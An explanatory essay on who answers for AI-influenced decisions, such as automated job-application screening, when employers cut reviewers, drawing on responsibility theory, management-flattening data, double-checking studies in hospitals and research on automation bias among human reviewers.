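# Accountability for AI-influenced decisions when fewer people review them

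## What accountability means and how review is being thinned

An AI-influenced decision is one that a person or an organisation makes after an AI system has supplied information, a score, a recommendation or a default. Employers make such decisions about job applicants, banks about borrowers, hospitals about patients, and software companies about the code they release. Organisations often put these decisions through review layers, which are points where someone other than the decision's author can check it and stop or change it. Many employers are now cutting staff and managers while adopting AI tools, which leaves fewer people to check decisions. This raises the practical question of whether anyone still catches the errors, and the moral and legal question of who should answer for the errors that nobody caught.

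### How far an AI system shapes a decision

AI can influence a decision a little or a lot. When an employer uses a tool to screen job applications, the tool may supply only information, such as a summary of each applicant's work history, for a person to weigh. It may add a score, but somebody still has to choose a cut-off. It may recommend rejecting the applicant. A default goes further, because the rejection takes effect unless somebody steps in. With automatic action, the tool sends the rejection letter itself, and the only human decision left is the earlier one to let it do so.

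The line between informing and recommending already matters in medicine. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe clinicians who follow a wrong AI recommendation and risk bearing all the liability, even though the system was at fault. They cite a study that for this reason urged health services to use only tools that present information until lawmakers revise product liability for AI. In daily use, the line is easy to cross without noticing. A tool that marks an application "reject" formally makes a recommendation, but if the application stays rejected unless the reader acts, the mark works as a default.

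In a hypothetical team, four people handle 1,000 job applications a month. An AI tool marks 200 of them "advance" and 800 "reject". Of the 800 rejected applicants, 750 are unsuitable for the job and 50 are suitable but wrongly rejected. One of the four people leads the team. The other three used to read the rejections in turn, and each could move an applicant back to "advance". Now only one of them reads the rejections, and the other two do other work.

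With 50 wrong rejections among the 800, a reader who agreed with every rejection without opening an application would be right 93.75% of the time but would miss all 50 people the review is meant to help. The employer might never find out, because it doesn't meet the applicants it turns away. Cutting the readers from three to one could leave more of the 50 rejected, and how many more depends on how often the three readers made the same mistakes.

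### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose one of the 50 complains and the employer agrees that the rejection was wrong. Asking who was responsible can then mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. Porter and colleagues add moral responsibility to his list and assume that the people they discuss have capacity, meaning powers such as understanding and self-control.

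| Kind | What has to hold | In the screening team |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The person or thing was a cause, though not necessarily the only or the main one | The tool that marked "reject"; the reader who left the mark in place |
| Role | A task or duty attaches to the person's position | The reader has to check rejections; the leader has to give her time for it |
| Moral | The person was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the result and, to deserve blame, fell short of a duty or a standard of care | The reader, if she had a real chance to spot the mistake; the leader, if he knew she had none |
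| Legal | The law's own conditions; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty covers | Possibly the employer, for what its employee did |

Porter and colleagues use a weak test for causation, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The tool's mark and the reader's inaction were enough together to keep the applicant out, but neither would have been enough alone, so both were causes. More people would have met this test under the old arrangement. When three readers all let a wrong rejection stand, all three helped to cause it, because any one of them could have reversed it.

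A person can therefore cause a harm without deserving blame for it. If one reader is allowed only twenty seconds for each application and another has ten minutes but spends them on her phone, both are equally causes of a wrong rejection, but only the second could easily have done better. A party can also be liable for a harm without causing it or deserving blame for it. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for a wrong that its employee committed, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the party that pays need not have contributed causally. Role responsibility can also fail before anyone suffers harm. *What's my role?* refers to a list of such failures, which includes duties that nobody has assigned, that have been assigned twice or that nobody has communicated. When the screening team lost two readers, perhaps nobody was given the job of checking rejections a second time.

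Porter and colleagues hold that an AI tool can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal duties. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and in their view it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act differently. An inquiry that concludes only that "the software got it wrong" has identified a cause but left the other three questions unanswered.

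### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its own conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition follows the one that Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, developed for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office.

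Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, without the last element, consequences. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise an actor is merely passing on information, but they need not actually be imposed. He interprets them broadly, to include fines, bad publicity and the forum's power to block a decision. The forum does not have to impose consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave it to parliament to act.

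Bovens's definition excludes several practices that are also called accountability. If the screening team's employer publishes a page about how its tool ranks applicants, that is only transparency, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the page. Consulting staff before buying the tool is participation, because it happens before the decision and accountability comes afterwards. Ordering the reader to apply certain criteria is control, which is a wider category than accountability. But if the team leader asks the reader each month to justify a handful of rejections, and can overrule her or change her duties, the arrangement meets every part of the definition. The rejected applicant, who has most at stake, is a forum only if she can demand an explanation and it may have consequences.

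In Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*|

Accountability can mean a virtue that people praise in an official, or a mechanism that lets a forum call that official to account. A conscientious reader who would gladly explain her decisions has the virtue, but the mechanism is missing if nobody ever asks her to explain them.

Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" in another sense, to mean deserving blame, which Bovens's relation does not imply. The reader may have to explain a rejection and have an excellent reason for it. An executive who cut the number of readers against advice may deserve blame but never be asked about it.

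### Three ways to thin review

Thinned review means fewer review layers, or the same layers with reviewers who have less time, knowledge or independence for each case. An employer can thin review by removing a layer, giving each reviewer more cases, or replacing a reviewer with software.

The most visible way to thin review is to remove a layer of it. The internet company Cloudflare cut about 20% of its workforce in 2026, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those who left were "measurers". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* that Prince's term covers middle management, finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition. Internal auditors check other people's work, so cutting their jobs directly reduces review.

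Heavier caseloads are harder to spot because the review layer still formally exists. *Workforce 2026*, a report by the consulting firm Korn Ferry (2026), says that when a role disappears, AI takes over a few key parts of it and the remaining staff take on the rest. Its survey found that 61% of employees were doing the work of more than one role and 62% had significantly heavier workloads than two years before. If applications to the screening team doubled and the tool still rejected four in five, the team's one reader would have 1,600 rejections to review each month and half as much time for each.

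The employer could instead buy a second AI tool to reread the 800 rejections. This would add a check, but the tool cannot bear a duty or answer to a forum. AI can also displace review informally. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* mentions research in which employees asked AI questions they would once have asked their manager. A manager who no longer hears those questions loses a chance to notice problems.

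### How far this has gone

The large surveys count managers, not review layers. Their usual measure is the span of control, the number of people who report to one manager. Harter, in *Span of Control*, gives figures from the polling company Gallup: the average span in the United States rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, and has grown by nearly 50% since 2013. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, writes that it has nearly doubled, which Gallup's own account does not support.)

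The average is misleading, though, because the median manager still leads five or six people and two-thirds lead fewer than ten. Harter attributes the latest rise largely to a two-percentage-point increase in the share of teams with 25 or more people. For example, if two managers in every hundred went from teams of 6 to teams of 66, the average would rise by 1.2 and the median would not change. So most managers' teams have not grown, while a small group of managers supervises far more people than before. Even a moderately sized team can leave a manager little time for checking, because managers spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work. In a forty-hour week, that leaves 24 hours, or two hours for each member of a team of twelve.

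The number of workers per manager has risen more steeply at small firms, from a lower base. Axios cites data from the payroll company Gusto on 8,500 small businesses, which had nearly six workers per manager, up from a little over three in 2019.

Cuts to management seem to be common. Goldman cites a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide in which about 41% said their employer had trimmed management layers. Korn Ferry (2025) reported 44% for the United States alone. The figure in the 2026 survey was 42%. Korn Ferry's announcement presents that as a share of organisations, but the respondents were individual professionals, many of whom may work for the same large employers. The figure also does not show how deep the cuts were.

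Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used online CVs rather than opinions to reconstruct the hierarchies of more than 3,100 US public firms. They ranked jobs by how people moved between them within a firm, and grouped jobs into a layer when people tended to move sideways between them. The average firm had ten layers, and hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023.

### How much of it AI caused

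Whether AI is causing firms to cut managers is in dispute. Ewens and Giroud found that firms reduced their layers after adopting AI, and Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, cites an earlier study by Babina and colleagues in which the share of mid-level and senior employees fell at firms that invested in AI. But Ewens and Giroud also found flatter hierarchies in firms that face stronger competition, which gives firms reasons both to buy AI and to cut managers. Other software may also play a part. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that firms hired fewer managers per worker after adopting tools for coordinating work.

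Employers seldom blame AI for job cuts. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, surveyed more than 250 human-resources leaders for a report of March 2026. Some 37% of their organisations had cut staff in the previous six months, but only 6% named AI as a primary reason, far fewer than named restructuring or financial pressure. Axios likewise judged that the cuts looked like a way to save money, partly to pay for AI. However, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a later Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, in which 38% expected fewer middle managers as AI spreads. The survey also found that ownership of AI-related decisions was often inconsistent or unclear.

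There is fairly good evidence that hierarchies are getting flatter, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. To a wrongly rejected applicant, it makes no difference whether software or a budget cut eliminated the reviewer's job.

Farach, an economist at Microsoft, offers a reason to think that AI can widen spans only so far. In his model each subordinate costs a manager a share *c* of working time, and AI lowers only the routine part of that cost:

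*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm has, *γ* is how effectively AI saves time, and *f* is a floor, the time a person must still spend on consequential decisions. The largest workable team is 1/*c*. If each subordinate takes 10% of a manager's time without AI, the limit is ten people. If AI could reduce that to a floor of 2%, the limit would approach fifty but never exceed it. With no floor, it would grow indefinitely. Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it, so the model can't be used to find the limit for a real team. It does help with cases like the Meta division that, according to Lichtenberg, has fifty employees per manager. Each employee there can have, on average, at most 2% of the manager's time, or 48 minutes of a forty-hour week. If their consequential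 decisions need more than that, some will get less scrutiny than they need.

These figures are an imperfect guide to review, because a management layer is not always a review layer. Ewens and Giroud set out three theories of what managers are for. Managers may monitor their subordinates, which is review. They may gather and pass on information, which need not involve checking anything. Or they may solve the problems their subordinates find too hard, in which case they see only the cases that somebody has recognised as difficult. A wrong rejection that looks routine never reaches such a manager, so removing the post would not make that error more likely to go uncorrected. Review layers can also disappear while the management structure stays the same. The screening team lost two of its three review layers, but its organisation chart still shows four people, one of them in charge.

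## Why several reviewers catch more errors than one, and when they do not

The screening team went from three readers to one, and how much it lost depends on what the other two were adding. A second reader hasn't spent the morning on the same pile, so she may notice a line the first reader skimmed. She may also know things the first reader doesn't. Someone who has worked in a warehouse will recognise that an "inventory lead" has done stock control, which a colleague from finance may miss.

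A review layer can be useful even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. It delays the rejection, which leaves time for a missing certificate to arrive. It may also make people more careful, because they know a colleague will inspect their work. And it gives the reviewer a chance to object, for instance that the tool's cut-off is too harsh. Whether she does depends partly on who will hear the objection. Junior nurses, for example, hesitate to challenge senior ones when checking medicines, according to a review of 14 studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

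### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered review is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each barrier between a hazard and a loss is a slice of cheese and the barrier's weaknesses are the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) explains that the holes open and close at random, and that harm follows when they all line up. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a US government page on patient safety, gives the example of surgery on the wrong body part. One slice is a convention for showing left and right on scans, another is the surgeon's signature on the correct spot, and a third is a check of that mark against the records in the operating room. In the screening team, each reader is a slice, and a hole is whatever makes her miss a wrong rejection, such as tiredness or an unfamiliar job title.

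Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the Swiss cheese model to 1987, when Reason and the engineer John Wreathall sketched it on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall brought the idea of defence in depth from the nuclear industry, where engineers put several barriers between a fault and a catastrophe. The early versions also included the managers whose decisions about training and resources weaken the barriers. In a 1993 version, Reason drew an arrow directly from management to the barriers, because accident reports had convinced him that a catastrophe could happen without any error on the front line. Similarly, an employer that gives a reader twenty seconds for each application has weakened the review before she opens the first one. The cheese first appeared in 2000, in a simplified drawing for doctors that left out the managers.

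Critics have mostly attacked that drawing. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson calls it a new version of the domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next, and objects that "independence of the barriers is assumed". Sidney Dekker argues that people who picture an organisation as separate parts will try to perfect each part and overlook how the parts affect one another. Others complain that the drawing does not explain what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics ignore the earlier versions, but they also quote Reason's admission that the model cannot be refuted, a weakness in a scientific theory.

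The reply defends Reason fairly, but people use the simplified drawing and disagree about what it means. Perneger surveyed 85 people, most of them in health policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although the model supports both answers.

Leveson's objection that safeguards may not be independent matters most for the screening team. If one management decision can weaken several safeguards at once, they will fail together far more often than they would if they were independent.

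### How many errors get past several readers

Let *c* now stand for a reader's catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that she detects and corrects. She misses the remaining share, 1 − *c*. If a second reader is as likely to catch an error that the first one missed as she is to catch any other, she will miss the same share of what is left, so the two together miss (1 − *c*) × (1 − *c*). With *n* readers of this kind, the share of errors that all of them miss is:

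(1 − *c*)ⁿ

Suppose each reader in the screening team catches 60% of the 50 wrong rejections. One reader misses 20 of them, two together miss 8, and three together miss about 3. Cutting the readers from three to one would then leave about another 17 suitable people rejected every month.

But suppose the readers look only at a summary of each application, which the AI tool has written, and 15 of the 50 summaries omit the very experience that made the applicant suitable. Nobody can catch those 15 errors. Let each reader catch six in seven of the other 35, which is 30. A lone reader still catches 30 of the 50, or 60%, and still misses 20. Extra readers can help only with the 5 visible errors that she missed, and they can do nothing about the 15. If *s* is the share of errors that nobody can see and *d* is each reader's catch rate for the rest, the share that everyone misses is:

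*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ

Here *s* is 30% and *d* is six-sevenths. However many readers the employer adds, the result never falls below *s*.

| Number of readers | Wrong rejections missed if the readers are independent | Wrong rejections missed if all read the same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 15.1 |
| 10 | Fewer than 0.01 | 15.0 |

Reviewers' independence therefore matters more than their number. If one reader kept using the summaries, and a second read the original applications and caught 60% of the errors of either sort, the pair would miss 8 of the 50. Three readers who all used the summaries, or even thirty, would miss nearly twice as many. Cutting from three readers to one also does much less damage if the three were already making the same mistakes. In that case, the cut loses about 5 additional suitable applicants a month rather than 17.

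The employer can't tell which situation it is in from one reader's catch rate, which is 60% in both. It would have to plant known errors and see whether the readers catch the same ones. An independent colleague would catch 60% of the errors that one reader catches, but a colleague working from the same summaries would catch 86%. Real errors don't divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. But if some are harder for everyone to spot, the errors the first reader misses will be harder than average, and the second reader will catch fewer of them than the simple formula predicts.

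### Where a second reviewer helps

A check is independent if the reviewer has not already seen the conclusion she is checking, and primed if she has. For example, a reader's check of an application is independent if she opens it before she knows how the tool marked it, but primed if she opens it under a red "reject" label.

Some of the strongest evidence for a second reviewer comes from systematic reviews of the medical literature, where researchers sift large numbers of abstracts for the few relevant studies, a task much like screening job applications. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) had 280 online participants make 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, and compared the decisions with two published reviews. A single reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies and two reviewers missed 3%. If the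 reviewers' errors were independent, two reviewers would be expected to miss about 2%, so the second reviewer brought nearly all the benefit that independence would allow.

Adding a second reviewer also led to more false alarms. The share of irrelevant abstracts that the reviewers correctly excluded fell from 79% to 69%. At those rates, one reader in the screening team would wrongly advance about 156 of the 750 unsuitable applicants, and two readers would advance about 235. Somebody would then have to interview or turn down each of them. A second reading also takes time. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, using a single reviewer cuts screening time by about 60%.

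Experiments on typing errors more clearly separate the effect of independent checking from the effect of adding people. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter data once, enter it once and look it over, or enter it twice so that any mismatch would reveal a mistake. The students who looked over their entries left about thirty times as many errors as those who entered everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. Looking over an entry is a primed check, because the wrong figure is already on the screen. Adding a person does not solve this problem. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, which describes an experiment with 412 undergraduates, notes that double entry is slow but finds more errors than having two partners read the data aloud.

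The benefit is smaller in harder work. Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, asked 100 people to copy out results from published drug trials and from trials of other treatments. Before cross-checking, the copied results contained errors for about 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After two people had worked on each study and cross-checked the results, these shares fell to 45% and 40%.

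Watson and Sides argue in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries rely on two-person checks with little evidence that they work. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) looked for such evidence outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* and found nine studies, on aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Most of the studies were only of fair quality, but this is still a poor record for such a common practice.

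How the two people work together may explain part of it. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) later had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs (*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*). Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. But the experiment compared two kinds of pair, so it doesn't show whether either is more accurate than one person working alone.

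### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals offer the most detailed evidence of how independent checks work in practice. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 1.0% of these independently. Another 92.5% had a primed check, usually because one nurse told the other what she was about to verify. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

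The required checks had no significant link to fewer errors. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an error with and without a check, was 0.89, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with either a useful benefit or a slight harm. The range is wide partly because nurses skipped or cut short so few of the required checks that only 231 doses were left for comparison. The written policy rarely led to independent checks. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, too few for the study to show whether independent checks work.

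For the other 1,577 doses the double-check was optional, and nurses chose to make one for 416 of them. Errors were less likely when they did (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a specific doubt and gets a considered answer. But the study was observational, so something other than the check may explain the difference. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who can concentrate may make fewer mistakes anyway. Westbrook, Li and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but could not adjust for others.

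Each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses, which helps to explain why nurses prime each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, traces primed checks to a rule that two nurses must sign for each medicine. Nurses had too few colleagues and too little time to check independently, so they used primed checks to get the second signature. The researchers judged these checks "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in her last three shifts.

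Zhao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a British children's hospital, where nurses followed the double-checking rules at least 90% of the time for 11 of the 15 steps but independently checked the dose calculation in fewer than a third of cases. That is the step where the second nurse has to work something out for herself. Across the studies in the review, the common reasons for skipping checks were heavy workloads, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse. A thinly staffed team is therefore likely to skip some checks and stop doing others independently, and its records may show only that two people signed.

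*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) tested enforced independence in a randomised trial with 82 nurses, who prepared medicines in a simulation with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. The formula predicts almost 89% for a pair, based on the lone nurses' catch rate, so the second nurse brought about half the expected gain. The second check also added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

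The benefit of working in pairs differed greatly by experience. Among nurses with at least five years in the job, the catch rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% that the formula predicts. Among newer nurses, it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. An employer that kept three readers but replaced the experienced ones with beginners might therefore lose much of the benefit of having three.

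Johanna Westbrook, who led both studies, concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they want one. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. We would expect this result if the second check caught almost nothing that the first nurse missed. It is weaker support for removing a check that does catch errors, or one that is the only safeguard. Hospitals also have bar-code scanners and electronic prescribing, while an applicant whom the screening team wrongly rejects may have no other protection.

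### When more reviewers make each one less careful

The formula treats a reader's catch rate as fixed, but people may change how they work when they know that others are also checking. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, contrast the engineer's view that each backup adds to safety with the psychological view that a person's effort depends on how reliable she thinks the other checkers are. Social loafing, the tendency to work less hard at a shared task, helps to explain why the newer nurses in the simulation caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

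*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people had to monitor and cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, the pairs did no better than one person. But when the partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs found more failures between them.

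A 25% drop in effort is serious, but it would not by itself make three readers worse than one. If each of the screening team's readers went from catching 60% of errors to catching 45%, and they remained independent, the three would miss about 8 of the 50 wrong rejections instead of 3. One diligent reader would miss 20. A 25% loss cancels the whole benefit of a second independent checker only when a person working alone would catch about nine errors in ten. If a person alone would catch fewer than that, and a pair still does no better than one person, the partners are probably also missing the same errors. The screening team would lose more from the blind spots in the shared summaries, which leave 15 errors uncaught, than from this drop in effort.

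Extra layers of protection can increase danger as well as waste effort. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and warned that adding them could make the sites less safe. The psychologist and designer Donald Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. The first is common-mode failure, in which a single event defeats every backup at once, as when an accident to a DC-10 airliner destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three of its hydraulic lines. The second is shirking, another name for social loafing. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks.

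Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, on which someone had apparently installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Bad luck among independent reviewers is an unlikely explanation. By the formula, even if each of 100 people had only a 5% chance of spotting the fault, all of them would miss it less than once in a hundred times. It is more likely that hardly any of them were in a position to see the switches, or that they were relying on one another.

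Overcompensation is the opposite of the deterrence that a review layer may provide. A team leader who trusts the readers to catch wrongly rejected applicants might set the tool to reject more people, which could add more wrong rejections than the readers reverse. A check probably makes people more careful if they expect it to expose their mistakes, and less careful if they expect it only to correct them.

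Norman also warns that conscientious staff will defeat a safeguard that stops them from getting their work done, as when they prop open locked doors or write down passwords that are too long to remember. If the screening software requires two readers to approve every rejection before it releases a shortlist, and a manager needs the shortlist by Friday, one reader may well enter both approvals.

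## How an AI recommendation changes the reviewer's judgement

The screening team's readers see the tool's red "reject" mark before they open an application, which primes every check they make. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's alerts, or the absence of alerts, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can affect readers who are neither lazy nor gullible. The mark changes a reader's starting point and how much work it takes to disagree, and because the tool is usually right, she stops expecting to find mistakes.

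### From seeing the mark to agreeing with it

A reviewer who sees the AI's "reject" before reading an application tends to anchor on it, looking for something strong enough to change the verdict instead of deciding what the verdict should be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

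| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing good advice, since these figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion. Expertise also helped somewhat in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

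An anchor also narrows the search for evidence. A reader who starts from "reject" looks for something to justify it, such as a gap in employment, and may stop reading when she finds it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the advice affects how readily doctors look beyond it. The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received either a single diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list of five still settled on it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw only one diagnosis, with or without the reasoning, did so in 25% to 31%. The researchers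 suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors don't consider diagnoses outside it.

The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning overrode about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, accepted more than 90% of its right ones, and were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four of their 20 cases, so this is limited evidence of how well they catch its mistakes.

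Agreeing is also usually less work than disagreeing. The screening reader can leave a rejection in place by doing nothing, but to reverse it she may have to write a reason and defend it to a hiring manager. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, and sceptics caught more errors. An employer could make the effort more equal by asking for a reason either way, but the reader would then have to write 800 reasons a month.

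Finally, a mostly correct tool makes few errors, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In the screening team, one rejection in 16 is wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking a majority vote among several students increased the share missed, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

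The screening team's rule is better than a majority vote because any one reader can reverse a rejection. If three readers each missed 51% of the errors independently, a majority vote would miss 52%, while the team's rule would miss 13%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because rarity makes all the readers more likely to make the same mistake.

Better tools can therefore make review harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument, citing an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a new version of the screening tool made 25 wrong rejections a month instead of 50, but the reader relaxed and caught only 30% of them instead of 60%. She would miss 17 or 18 a month, only slightly fewer than the 20 she missed before.

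### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A screening reader who upholds a "reject" mark on an application that plainly shows the required experience makes a commission error. If the tool also flags doubtful cases for a closer look, and the reader misses a wrong rejection because it has no flag, she makes an omission error.

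Commission errors can do great harm when a whole organisation makes them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

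In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge or the map required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

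Students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. (The report also gives an average of 2.44 misses out of six, which implies 59% accuracy rather than 65%.) When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in an average of 3.92 of the six cases, even though the correct information was on their screens. Yet the aid raised accuracy over all 100 events from 83.7% to 88.7%. An employer that tracked only overall accuracy would consider such a tool a success and wouldn't notice that its staff had become worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

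On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. But those who made more errors were more likely to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Telling the screening reader that the tool makes mistakes may therefore achieve little if she still thinks that finding them is mainly the tool's job.

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to commission or omission errors. Ordering students to verify every instruction, or showing the word "Verify" next to each one on the screen, made no difference either. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but did not reduce omission errors.

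The second person, the "co-pilot", was poorly placed to make an independent check because they used the same aid as the pilot and also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The experiment is a fair test of a busy second reader who sees the same red mark, but it provides little evidence about one who reads the application without it.

### Professionals working with language models

Students in a simulated cockpit differ greatly from professionals doing the work they trained for. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers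 Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, the first group scored about 28 points lower on each of them. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the first group would have done better without any AI.

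In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology first answered each question alone. They then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

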